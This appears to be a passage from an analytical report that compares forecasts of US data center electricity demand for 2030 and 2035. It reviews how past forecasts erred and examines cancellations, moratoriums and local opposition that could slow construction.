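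Forecasters also use some of the same data and draw on each other's work. For an earlier study, *Powering Data Centers* (2024), EPRI took its project data from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield and from Baxtel, a commercial database of data centers. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues also used Baxtel to forecast data centers in ERCOT. For national growth, they relied on published forecasts from Berkeley Lab, BNEF and others. They acknowledge that some of these organizations describe their methods only in general terms, so they had to rely partly on the organizations' reputations.

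Rosenberg and colleagues note that their results are consistent with national forecasts of data centers' share of electricity. They took their growth rates from such forecasts, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. BNEF maintains its own database, but it tracks many of the same announcements as Baxtel. BNEF's analysts also compare their work with other forecasts, and told Utility Dive that the base case was in the middle of outside estimates.

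Even forecasts based on chips and those based on projects are not fully independent, because both depend on the same companies' investment plans. A cloud company that plans a new campus also orders chips to fill it. If investors lose confidence in AI, the company may cancel both the campus and the chips, and both kinds of forecast would be too high.

The date of a forecast seems to matter more than its method. Smith and colleagues note that the International Energy Agency used a method much like theirs in early 2025 and estimated about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than their own estimate. BNEF's implied estimate rose by about half in the first seven months of 2026. Forecasts made in the same year with different methods now agree more closely than forecasts made a year apart with similar methods. Forecasters are probably all responding to the same surge in investment, so their agreement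 is better evidence of what companies currently plan than of whether they will carry out those plans.

### Why neither supports a figure for 2035

Neither Berkeley Lab nor EPRI gives a figure for 2035, so neither supports BNEF's 20%. Berkeley Lab's server data ends in 2029, and Smith and colleagues extended it by one year to 2030. EPRI also stops at 2030 because it expects later demand to depend mainly on projects that companies have not yet announced.

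Rosenberg and colleagues think a list of known projects is a strong basis for a forecast only through 2027. When they counted just the known projects in ERCOT, including cryptocurrency mines, projected capacity rose from about 10 GW in 2025 to 44 GW in 2028, then by 1 GW over the next two years. Growth nearly stopped because the list included few projects for those years, not because demand was expected to level off. To forecast beyond the known projects, they had to assume how many new ones would appear.

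Even a correct forecast for 2030 would leave a wide range of possible shares for 2035. Suppose data centers use Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh in 2030 and other customers' use grows by no more than 0.9% a year. If data centers' use stops growing in 2030, they will account for 13% to 14% of US electricity use in 2035. If it keeps growing at the 21% a year that Berkeley Lab expects from 2026 to 2030, they will account for 28% to 30%. Reaching BNEF's 20% would require growth of roughly 9% to 11% a year after 2030, about half that rate.

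## Other forecasts, and all of them on one scale

Rhodium Group, which models the US energy system, is one of the few forecasters besides BNEF to publish a figure for 2035. Its report *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 12% of the electricity generated in the US in 2035, or 18% if their demand grows faster, compared with BNEF's forecast of 20%.

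### Rhodium Group's two paths

Rhodium works from other analysts' forecasts rather than counting projects or chips. Its September 2025 baseline is a "middle-of-the-road" path through those forecasts, in which data centers reach 10% of generation in 2030. By early 2026, new forecasts were higher than the highest ones from a year before, so Carter and colleagues added a faster path that reaches 14% in 2030. They increased the annual growth rate by 30% through 2030 and by 25% through 2035. A 30% increase would raise growth of 12% a year to about 16%.

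The published shares imply a bigger difference between the two paths than the growth rates do. In the baseline, demand nearly doubles between 2024 and 2030, growing about 12% a year. Growth of 16% a year would make demand in 2030 about 21% higher than in the baseline. But a 14% share requires nearly 50% more electricity than a 10% share, if other customers use the same amount. Rhodium may also have raised its starting figure.

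The forecasters Rhodium reviewed include BNEF, EPRI, Berkeley Lab and Goldman Sachs, so Rhodium's paths are not independent evidence. They are more useful for showing where the middle and upper part of the range of forecasts lay in spring 2026. BNEF's December 2025 forecast for 2035, which works out to about 12% of US electricity, matched Rhodium's baseline. BNEF's July forecast is above Rhodium's faster path.

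The disagreement is mostly about the years after 2030. BNEF's 12% share for 2030 is below Rhodium's faster path, but its 20% for 2035 is above it. If other customers' use grows by 0.9% a year, BNEF's shares imply that data centers' electricity use will grow by about 14% a year from 2030 to 2035. Rhodium's faster path implies about 7%, and its baseline about 5%. BNEF's forecast for capacity grows by only about 10% a year over that period, so utilization would have to rise from about 54% to 64% to match the published shares.

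Rhodium's *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), published eight days after BNEF's forecast, projects that data centers' electricity use will double between 2025 and 2032 and reach 17% of US demand in 2040. That is about 860 TWh, less than BNEF's forecast implies for 2035. Steady growth between 2032 and 2040 would put the share at about 13% or 14% in 2035. Rhodium raised its 2040 figure by 11% from its outlook a year earlier, while BNEF raised its 2035 figure by 83% in seven months.

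Neither Rhodium study tests whether the grid can supply this much power. Kolus and colleagues assume the grid meets the demand, within broad limits on new power plants, and do not model on-site power. In the faster path, existing coal and gas plants supply 55–85% of the extra electricity in 2030 by running more often, because developers have too little time to build new ones. By 2035, the whole power system costs 13–15% more to run in the faster path than in the baseline. Household rates are about 2% higher and commercial rates about 3% lower, because data centers buy much of the extra electricity at commercial rates.

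### 451 Research and Bank of America

In April 2026, 451 Research forecast that data centers will need 183.2 GW from the grid in 2030, according to S&P Global. This forecast, one of the highest for that year, covers hyperscale and leased data centers and cryptocurrency mines, including cooling. It leaves out data centers that other companies own and run for themselves, as S&P Global (2025) explained when 451 Research published its previous forecast.

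That forecast, from September 2025, was 134.4 GW, and the firm's June 2025 forecast was 117.1 GW. The firm raised its figure for 2030 by 56% in ten months.

S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 451 Research's base forecast of electricity use as 366 TWh in 2025 and 728 TWh in 2030, although *Soaring data center demand for power spurs coal, natural gas, and nuclear* (Jaffe, 2025) describes the 728 TWh as the low end. The 728 TWh is 62% of what the 134.4 GW in the September forecast would use if it ran at full power all year. At the same utilization, the capacity in the April forecast would use about 995 TWh.

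Bank of America's analysts think data centers could add roughly 125 GW of load over five years, Utility Dive reported. That is similar to 451 Research's forecast of 119 GW between 2025 and 2030.

In its coverage of the bank's analysis, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026) reports that data center demand will outpace utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. But 125 GW is only 32 GW more than the 93 GW the bank expects regulated utilities to add. The larger gap probably covers the needs of all customers, not just data centers.

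### The two energy agencies

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has one of the lowest forecasts. In April 2025 it projected that US data centers would use 425 TWh in 2030, up 130% from 2024, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*.

The IEA has since kept its central projection close to that path. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that data centers worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, despite the surge in announced projects. One bottleneck is a shortage of the memory used in AI chips, which it expects to last through at least 2027. It sees more room for higher growth after 2030, once manufacturers and power companies have expanded.

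The IEA also expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. That range includes the 21 GW that BNEF's base case would need if the grid connected 10 GW a year.

The Energy Information Administration's forecast is lower still, but it covers only servers and its main results are for 2050. The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers will use 446 to 818 TWh that year. The EIA counts cooling separately and projects that it will use 84 TWh more in the high-demand case than in the baseline.

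The EIA starts from a low estimate of current use, with servers at 7% of commercial electricity use in 2025. Commercial customers use roughly 1,500 TWh a year, so servers use about 100 TWh, or perhaps 145 TWh with cooling and electrical losses. If server use grew at a steady rate to the high-demand figure of 818 TWh in 2050, it would reach about 230 TWh in 2035. Even with 40% more for cooling and losses, the total would be about a third of what BNEF's 20% implies.

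### Utilities' combined forecast

Grid Strategies adds up the demand forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with FERC. The latest survey listed in its *Load Growth Forecast Reports* is *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, November 2025). It found that planners expected peak demand to grow by 166 GW in five years, compared with 24 GW in the 2022 forecasts.

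Data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW. Wilson and colleagues think this is about 25 GW too high, because market analysts had forecast growth of not much more than 65 GW. One of those analysts, the investment bank TD Cowen, had based its forecast on chip shipments in mid-2024, so the benchmark was already old. Forecasts have risen a great deal since. BNEF now expects developers to add 71 GW from 2026 to 2030, which is above the 65 GW but below the utilities' 90 GW.

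Planners also seem to overestimate how steadily new customers will use power. Their forecasts imply a load factor of 96% for all new demand. Dominion measured 82% for large data centers in 2024, and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, plans for 80%. Wilson and colleagues call values close to 100% unrealistic and suspect that some planners assume them.

### The forecasts compared

The table converts the forecasts to the same units. Numbers marked "(62%)" come from converting between GW and TWh at 62% utilization, the rate implied by 451 Research's figures. Numbers in italics come from converting between TWh and share of US electricity, assuming other customers use 4,130 TWh in 2030 and 4,320 TWh in 2035. A plus sign means growth over about five years instead of a total.

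| Forecast | GW, 2030 | TWh, 2030 | Share, 2030 | GW, 2035 | TWh, 2035 | Share, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | 78 (62%) | 425 | *9%* | | | |
| Rhodium baseline, September 2025 | 85 (62%) | *459* | 10% | 108 (62%) | *589* | 12% |
| 451 Research, September 2025 | 134 | 728 | *15%* | | | |
| Utilities, November 2025 | +90 | | | | | |
| EPRI medium, 2026 | 106 (62%) | *575* | 13% | | | |
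| Rhodium faster growth, April 2026 | 124 (62%) | *672* | 14% | 175 (62%) | *948* | 18% |
| 451 Research, April 2026 | 183 | 995 (62%) | *19%* | | | |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | 119 (62%) | 649 | 11.8% | | | |
| Bank of America, July 2026 | +125 | | | | | |
| BNEF, July 2026 | 118 | *563* | 12% | 194 | *1,080* | 20% |

EPRI's 575 TWh is the previous section's estimate, based on EPRI's implied total for other customers. The growth figures from utilities and Bank of America are for load, which may be lower than the data centers' capacity. Rhodium's shares are percentages of generation, which slightly exceeds consumption because power lines lose some electricity, so its TWh figures may be a little low.

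### Why forecasts for 2030 differ by more than 100 GW

BNEF found that the lowest and highest forecasts for 2030 differ by more than 100 GW, Axios reported. If the highest is 451 Research's 183 GW, the lowest is about 80 GW, close to the IEA's 78 GW in the table. Carter and colleagues found that forecasts of electricity use differ by more than the combined use of California and Florida, which is roughly 500 TWh. That spread is similar to BNEF's, since 100 GW of data centers at 62% utilization would use about 540 TWh.

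Differences in how forecasters count unbuilt projects are enough to produce a spread this large. EPRI's three scenarios use the same list of projects but span about 100 GW.

Publication date matters almost as much, because forecasts have been rising and comparing old ones with new ones makes analysts seem to disagree more than they do. 451 Research's forecast rose by 66 GW between June 2025 and April 2026, and BNEF's rose by 40 GW between December and July. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a range 60% higher than its previous one. In June 2025, 451 Research forecast 117 GW for 2030, almost exactly what BNEF forecast a year later.

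Some of the spread arises because some forecasts count only computing equipment and others count whole facilities, a difference of about 40 GW in EPRI's highest scenario. Differences in coverage are harder to measure. Counting cryptocurrency mines raises 451 Research's total, but leaving out companies' own data centers lowers it.

Utilization affects the GW figures only for forecasts that start with electricity use, such as the IEA's. BNEF starts with a list of projects, so its assumed utilization changes the TWh and the share of US electricity but not the GW.

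Total US electricity use affects only data centers' share of it, not the forecasts of how much electricity they will use. The total has grown by 2.1% a year over the last five years, faster than the EIA expects from now on, according to an extract from the EIA's outlook published on REGlobal. Utilities expect growth of 5.7% a year through 2030, which would bring the total to about 5,540 TWh, close to the figure Berkeley Lab used to calculate its 11.8% share.

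The utilities' total is probably too high. It would fall to about 5,180 TWh with a load factor of 80% for new demand and without the 25 GW that Wilson and colleagues consider overstated. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would then be 12.5% of US electricity. S&P Global's total is similar, at up to 5,200 TWh of generation in 2030, according to Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026).

Data centers' share in 2035 also depends on how much electricity the US uses in total. The consultancy ICF expects US electricity use to grow 39% by 2035, according to Howland (2026), *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*. Growth of 39% from 2025 would bring the total to about 5,830 TWh. At 62% utilization, BNEF's 194 GW of data centers would use 18% of that. If other customers used no more than they do now, data centers would use 21% of the resulting total.

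### The dispute over today's figure

Forecasters also disagree about how much electricity data centers already use. The shares in this table are percentages of the 4,195 TWh that the US used in 2025.

| Source | Capacity or grid demand, 2025 | Electricity use, 2025 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | | 234 TWh | 5.6% |
| BNEF | 47 GW | 248 TWh | 5.9% |
| 451 Research | 64 GW | 366 TWh | 8.7% |

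Berkeley Lab's and BNEF's figures nearly agree when compared for the same year. The choice of national total can also explain a small part of any difference. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* puts US demand in 2025 at 4,051 TWh, and using that total would raise BNEF's share from 5.9% to 6.1%.

451 Research's estimate is much higher, and differences in coverage do not clearly explain why. EPRI also counts cryptocurrency mines but puts data centers at only 4% to 5% of US electricity today. BNEF's published shares suggest that it counts whole facilities. If it instead counted only computing equipment, cooling could explain why 451 Research's 64 GW is 37% more than BNEF's 47 GW.

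451 Research's forecast is 17 GW higher than BNEF's in 2025 and 65 GW higher in 2030, partly because 451 Research counts more data centers at the start. If those extra data centers do not grow at all, they account for 17 GW of the 2030 gap, or about a quarter. If they grow as fast as BNEF expects the rest to grow, they account for 44 GW, or about two thirds. The remainder comes from 451 Research's faster growth rate.

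The IEA's forecast for worldwide data center electricity use in 2030 is 40% lower than 451 Research's, entirely because it starts from a much lower estimate for 2025. 451 Research estimates that data centers used 860 TWh in 2025 and will use 1,587 TWh in 2030, according to S&P Global. The IEA's figures are 485 and 950 TWh. The IEA expects slightly faster growth, at 96% compared with 85%.

Berkeley Lab's estimate is the best reason to prefer BNEF's figure for the present, although BNEF could still be missing some existing data centers.

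### Whether BNEF's base case is conservative

BNEF's analysts describe the base case as relatively conservative and in the middle of outside estimates. It is in the middle for 2030 capacity, where BNEF's 118 GW is the median of the table's seven totals, excluding 451 Research's older forecast. It is conservative compared with 451 Research and Bank of America, but not compared with the IEA or Rhodium's baseline.

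BNEF's 2030 share of 12% is also near the middle, between Rhodium's 10% and 14% and one percentage point below EPRI's medium scenario.

BNEF's share for 2035 is the highest in the table, eight percentage points above Rhodium's baseline and two above Rhodium's faster path. BNEF's 194 GW is about 11% more than the capacity calculated for that faster path. Rhodium's estimates are a weak basis for comparison because they come from a single firm that relied on other analysts' forecasts. But Rhodium's main path still reaches only about 13% or 14% in 2035 in the July update, so the forecasts' different dates are unlikely to be the only reason for the gap.

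BNEF's forecast of 194 GW by 2035 looks less extreme next to 451 Research's forecast that data centers will need 183 GW by 2030. If 451 Research is right, demand would have to grow by only 11 GW over the following five years to reach BNEF's figure.

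## How earlier forecasts of data center electricity turned out

Analysts have forecast the electricity use of computers since the 1990s. Two prominent forecasts, from 1999 and 2007, were much too high, while most of those checked here from 2016 onward were too low.

### The overestimates of 1999 and 2007

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected in *Forbes* that within a decade "half of the electric grid will be powering the digital-Internet economy". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the argument it started. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, or about 8% of US electricity. Adding other computers and chip manufacturing brought their total to 13%.

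Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Huber and Mills's numbers against measurements. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture the equipment. Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, but a computer and monitor drew 150 to 200 watts. Correcting this and other inputs cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of eight, to about 36 TWh.

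Much of the error came from the inflated starting point. If other electricity use stayed flat, computers' use would have to grow by about 21% a year to go from 13% of the US total to half in ten years. The same growth from a starting share of 3% would have brought them to only 17%. Even 17% would probably have been too high, since data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, although that figure leaves out computers in homes and offices.

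National statistics were also early evidence against Huber and Mills. Growth in electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year in the late 1990s, when internet use was growing rapidly. If Huber and Mills had been right, growth in sales should have sped up.

The energy analyst Amory Lovins, who disputed the claim in 1999, thinks forecasters are now repeating the mistake with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he says that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants after the first scare. He also wrote that data centers' share of US electricity had barely risen in 2024, from 4.4% to 4.5%. That argument is weaker now that Berkeley Lab puts the 2024 share at 4.7% and expects data centers' use to have grown by 22% in 2025. Berkeley Lab and BNEF nearly agree on current use, so an error like the one in 1999 is unlikely.

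The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), working with a team led by Berkeley Lab researchers, made a much more careful forecast in a 2007 report to Congress. EPA (2007) estimated that data centers had used 61 TWh in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000, and forecast that they would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace.

Growth slowed sharply. Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, estimated that US data centers' electricity use rose by about 36% over those five years. It would have risen by 93% if the trends expected in 2007 had continued. Koomey's high estimate, 53%, used the actual number of servers and assumed a small improvement in cooling. His low estimate, 20%, also assumed that the average server's power use had stopped growing and that cooling had improved a little more. The 36% is the midpoint of the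 two.

Most of the error therefore came from the number of servers. Companies bought fewer after the 2008 financial crisis, and they needed fewer because of virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several. EPA had considered how better technology could save electricity, but its main forecast relied on a market projection of server sales that did not include the recession.

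### Why electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s

Data centers' electricity use then barely grew for several years, even as people began streaming video and companies moved their software online. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, an earlier edition of the study by Smith and colleagues, estimated that it grew 4% from 2010 to 2014. Berkeley Lab calculated that if efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level, data centers would have needed over 600 TWh more electricity during the decade.

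In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, Koomey summarizes a study of data centers worldwide from 2010 to 2018. The energy needed for a given amount of computing fell by about 20% a year. At that rate, computing could grow sixfold over eight years without using more electricity. Chips and storage drives became more efficient, and operators made three other large improvements.

One was using servers more fully. An idle server still draws a lot of power, so spreading work thinly across many servers wastes electricity. Suppose a server draws 240 watts when idle and 400 watts when fully busy. Five servers that are each 10% busy draw 1,280 watts in total. If virtualization moves all their work to one server and the other four are switched off, that server is 50% busy and draws 320 watts, which is 75% less. In the worldwide study, the average number of servers needed for each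 workload fell by a factor of five.

Operators also improved cooling and reduced electrical losses. Koomey assumed that PUE, a data center's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses, averaged 2.0 in 2005. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the US average fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023. A drop from 2.0 to 1.4 cuts a data center's total electricity use by 30% if its computing equipment uses the same amount.

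The third improvement was that companies moved computing from their own server rooms to large cloud and colocation sites, which usually have better cooling. Cloud sites also usually keep their servers busier. In-house data centers accounted for more than 60% of servers' electricity use in 2014 but a little over 10% in 2023.

The industry has already achieved nearly all the savings from this move. If all the remaining in-house servers moved and halved their electricity use, servers' total use would fall by only about 5%. Better cooling could save 14% by lowering the national average PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, the figure Epoch AI uses for hyperscalers, but new AI data centers are already close to that level.

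Using servers more fully could save more electricity, especially when running AI models. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers doing this work will be busy only 20% of the time in 2030. By their formula, two such servers rated at 10 kW each would draw 6.4 kW in total. One server doing the work of both would be busy 40% of the time and draw 4.4 kW, or 31% less. Companies may not be able to save that much, because they keep spare servers for the busiest hours.

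AI chips also continue to do more computing per watt, but companies have used the gains to do far more computing. Koomey wrote in his summary of the worldwide study that efficiency could still improve enough after 2018 to keep electricity use roughly constant while computing doubled once more. In the United States, data centers' electricity use more than doubled over the next five years. Another decade of flat electricity use would therefore require much slower growth in computing or new ways to save electricity.

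### The underestimates since 2016

In 2016, Berkeley Lab's researchers expected US data centers' electricity use to remain nearly flat, and none of their scenarios allowed for a surge in demand. They projected that data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020, only 4% more than in 2014. Their other scenarios assumed greater efficiency and gave lower figures, down to about 40 TWh.

Shehabi and colleagues later estimated that data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. At a constant growth rate, they would have used about 106 TWh in 2020. The true figure was probably lower because growth was accelerating, but Shehabi and colleagues say it was above every scenario in the 2016 report. That report's projections ended in 2020, but extending its main trend to 2023 gives about 75 TWh, less than half of the estimated use that year.

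Shehabi and colleagues explain that the 2016 scenarios did not capture the rise of AI. Servers with AI chips used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Ordinary servers' use also roughly doubled, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023, which accounted for around 40% of the growth in servers' electricity use. Savings like those of the early 2010s were no longer keeping up with the growth in ordinary computing.

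By May 2024, forecasters expected growth but still seem to have expected too little. EPRI projected that data centers would use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 4% in 2023, according to S&P Global (2024). In the lowest of its four scenarios, people made limited use of AI tools, efficiency improved a lot, and data centers' electricity use grew by 3.7% a year. In the highest, AI spread rapidly, efficiency improved little, and electricity use grew by 15% a year.

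It is too early to judge a forecast for 2030, but EPRI's two lower scenarios (4.6% and 5% of US electricity) already look too low. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2025 works out to 5.6%. Its estimates for 2023 and 2025 imply growth of about 15% a year, the same as in EPRI's highest scenario. The low scenario EPRI published in 2026 is about the same as the highest one it published in 2024.

The International Energy Agency's forecast from the same period was also low. According to S&P Global, the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 260 TWh in 2026. Berkeley Lab's central case for that year is about 300 TWh. The IEA started from a high estimate of 200 TWh for 2022, so it underestimated growth by more than the roughly 40 TWh difference between the two 2026 figures.

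Even 451 Research's June 2025 forecast, made only six months ahead, was 10% too low. It predicted demand of 58 GW, and the actual figure was 64.4 GW. S&P Global reports that demand rose by 25% in 2025, which implies about 51.5 GW a year earlier. If 451 Research started from that figure, it expected growth of 6.5 GW, half the actual increase.

One recent forecast, by Shehabi and colleagues, was instead slightly high. Smith and colleagues later estimated that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the forecast's range. The estimate was low mainly because of lower reported shipments of AI chips and new assumptions about how much power servers use to run trained models.

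### Utilities' demand forecasts

Utilities have been forecasting total demand for longer, and their forecasts have usually been too high. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compared actual demand through 2014 with forecasts in plans that 12 utilities in the western United States filed in the early and mid-2000s. Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated growth in electricity use. Of the 11 that forecast peak demand, eight overestimated its growth. Actual growth was slowest at the utilities that had forecast the fastest growth.

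The 2008–2009 recession explains part of the error, but the utilities also kept expecting a quick recovery. They lowered their forecasts after the recession and overestimated demand again. As a group, they still added about as much generating capacity as they had planned, some of which replaced about 2.5 GW of old plants that closed.

Errors were generally larger at utilities with more industrial customers. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this is because a single large customer can greatly change demand by arriving or leaving, and utilities struggle to predict when that will happen. Data centers pose the same problem on a larger scale.

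The study covers one region during a period of unexpectedly slow growth, so it does not show that utilities always overestimate demand. In 2022, planners nationwide expected peak demand to grow by 24 GW, according to Wilson and colleagues. That is only about 0.6% a year, while US electricity use has recently grown by about 2% a year. Peak demand and annual use can grow at different rates, but the 2022 forecast was probably too low.

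### Past errors and the forecast for 2035

The table compares four of these forecasts with what happened. The 2011 outcome is calculated from Berkeley Lab's 2016 estimates, and the 2026 outcome is Berkeley Lab's projection.

| Forecast | Time ahead | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research, 2025 | 6 months | 58 GW in 2025 | 64 GW | 10% too low |
| IEA, 2024 | about 2 years | 260 TWh in 2026 | about 300 TWh | 13% too low |
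| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | 4 years | 73 TWh in 2020 | up to 106 TWh | up to 31% too low |
| EPA, 2007 | 4 years | 100 TWh in 2011 | about 68 TWh | 47% too high |

The forecasts that looked further ahead had larger errors. Four forecasts by different organizations are too few to show that this is generally true, but it would be unsurprising, since distant forecasts depend much less on data centers already under construction.

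BNEF forecasts 118 GW for 2030, about four and a half years ahead. If that forecast is as far off as the two four-year forecasts in the table, actual capacity will be between about 80 and 171 GW, which is close to the range of current forecasts for 2030. The same percentage errors in the 2035 forecast would give a range of about 132 to 281 GW, and the longer horizon is a reason to expect larger errors. These ranges illustrate how wrong careful forecasters have been and are not estimates of probability.

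Recent underestimates are only weak evidence that the 2035 forecast is also too low. BNEF underestimated capacity at the end of 2025 by about as much as 451 Research underestimated demand, but both firms missed the same surge in construction, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The errors are still a reason to take high forecasts for the next few years seriously, because developers built more than analysts expected despite shortages of power and equipment.

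Forecasters have most often gone wrong by assuming that recent trends would continue. EPA expected rapid growth to continue just before it slowed, and Berkeley Lab expected demand to stay flat just before it rose sharply. BNEF made its July 2026 forecast during a boom, so the forecast might be too high for the same reason, although it already assumes that percentage growth will slow after 2030.

None of these examples is a good test of a ten-year forecast. Only Huber and Mills forecast that far ahead, and they started from badly wrong data. EPA limited its forecast to five years because forecasts of equipment sales went no further, and because it thought no one could reasonably predict such a fast-changing industry beyond that. BNEF's forecast extends almost twice as far, to 2035.

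## What could keep construction below the forecast

BNEF already assumes that much of the capacity developers have announced will not open by 2035. Its estimate for the Texas audit implies a US pipeline of a little over 250 GW, and its base case has 147 GW opening between the end of 2025 and 2035. That leaves an allowance of roughly 100 GW, or about 11 GW a year, for projects that developers cancel or finish after 2035. Total capacity would fall below the forecast 194 GW only if cancellations and delays exceeded that allowance. The allowance is larger if the 147 GW includes projects that companies have not yet announced.

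### First-time developers

The 52 large projects from companies that have never built a data center total 87 GW, an average of 1.7 GW each. Experienced developers are also attempting much larger projects than before. BNEF measures this with a scaling factor:

scaling factor = size of the project ÷ size of the developer's largest completed project

A project's scaling factor is its size divided by the size of the largest project its developer has completed. The median for the 100 largest US projects was 8.7 at the end of 2025, up from 2.1 in early 2015, according to BloombergNEF. A developer that has built nothing larger than 100 MW would reach 8.7 by announcing an 870 MW campus. The ratio can't be calculated for a company with no completed project, so the median presumably leaves out first-time developers.

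BNEF thinks developers' inexperience "may not lead to cancellations but it increases execution risk", meaning the risk that a project opens late or runs into trouble. Its data on development times fit this view, since developers other than hyperscalers take 2.7 years longer to secure land, power and permits, but only about five months longer to build. A struggling newcomer can also sell its site to a more experienced company, because land with a grid connection is valuable. BNEF is less sure about West Texas, where it is watching for signs that risk is rising.

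A project delayed past 2035 lowers that year's total as much as a canceled one. If BNEF expects first-time developers to finish 60% of their 87 GW by 2035, they supply about 52 GW, more than a third of the growth. If half of that opened in 2036 or later, the 2035 total would be about 168 GW. BNEF has not said publicly whether it uses a lower completion rate for first-time developers.

### Moratoriums and local opposition

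On July 14, 2026, a week before BNEF published its forecast, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year while the state writes new rules, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act alone. Her order halted a small part of the national pipeline, about $10 billion of development according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

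Similar bills have mostly failed or stalled elsewhere. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, found moratorium proposals in 14 states in early 2026. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, according to its *Q1 2026* (2026). Latitude Media reported that by July, 15 legislatures had considered a temporary ban and nearly half of the attempts had failed. States have generally chosen instead to protect customers from higher electricity costs, as Oregon and Vermont have done.

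However, seven in ten registered voters said in May 2026 that they would oppose a data center near their home, up from four in ten the previous August, according to a poll in Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026).

Local governments have stopped more projects than states have. Opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to the climate consultancy Relae (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Of the 16, local governments formally rejected seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

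Other counts are very different. The table draws on Data Center Watch, Relae, BNEF and Heatmap, a news site whose research service tracks local disputes. Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported some of the Data Center Watch figures. The 2025 cancellation figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

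| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | | $260 billion |
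| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| BNEF | January–July 2026 | Canceled | 20 | |

Data Center Watch's counts are the highest partly because they include delayed projects, such as those waiting for a second zoning vote, even if developers later build them. BNEF's count of 20 includes only cancellations.

The organizations also start from different lists of projects. Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter, as many as BNEF had counted by late July. Heatmap searches local media and regulatory filings, so it can find proposals that never entered BNEF's database.

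The reason a developer drops a project can also be unclear. According to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026), Natelli Investments blamed changes to zoning rules when it dropped a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, but residents had also protested and petitioned against it.

The dollar figures are even less certain. Heatmap estimates that about $130 billion of its $260 billion total came in the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same months. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

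The dollar value of cancellations can be roughly converted to gigawatts, the unit BNEF uses. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW. The dollar value of cancellations was higher in the third quarter of 2026 alone than in all of 2025. If the value per gigawatt was the same in both years, cancellations came to more than 4.7 GW in the third quarter and more than 9 GW in the first nine months of 2026.

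At the third quarter's pace, opposition would stop about 19 GW a year, well above the roughly 11 GW that BNEF's forecast seems to allow for all failures. But many of these projects were probably never in BNEF's pipeline, and some developers will try again elsewhere. The pipeline also grew by 101 GW in about seven months, so developers announced far more capacity than they lost. In July, BNEF analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha described opposition as a factor but not yet a major one, according to Inside Climate News. Her view was reasonable then but is less so given the third-quarter figures.

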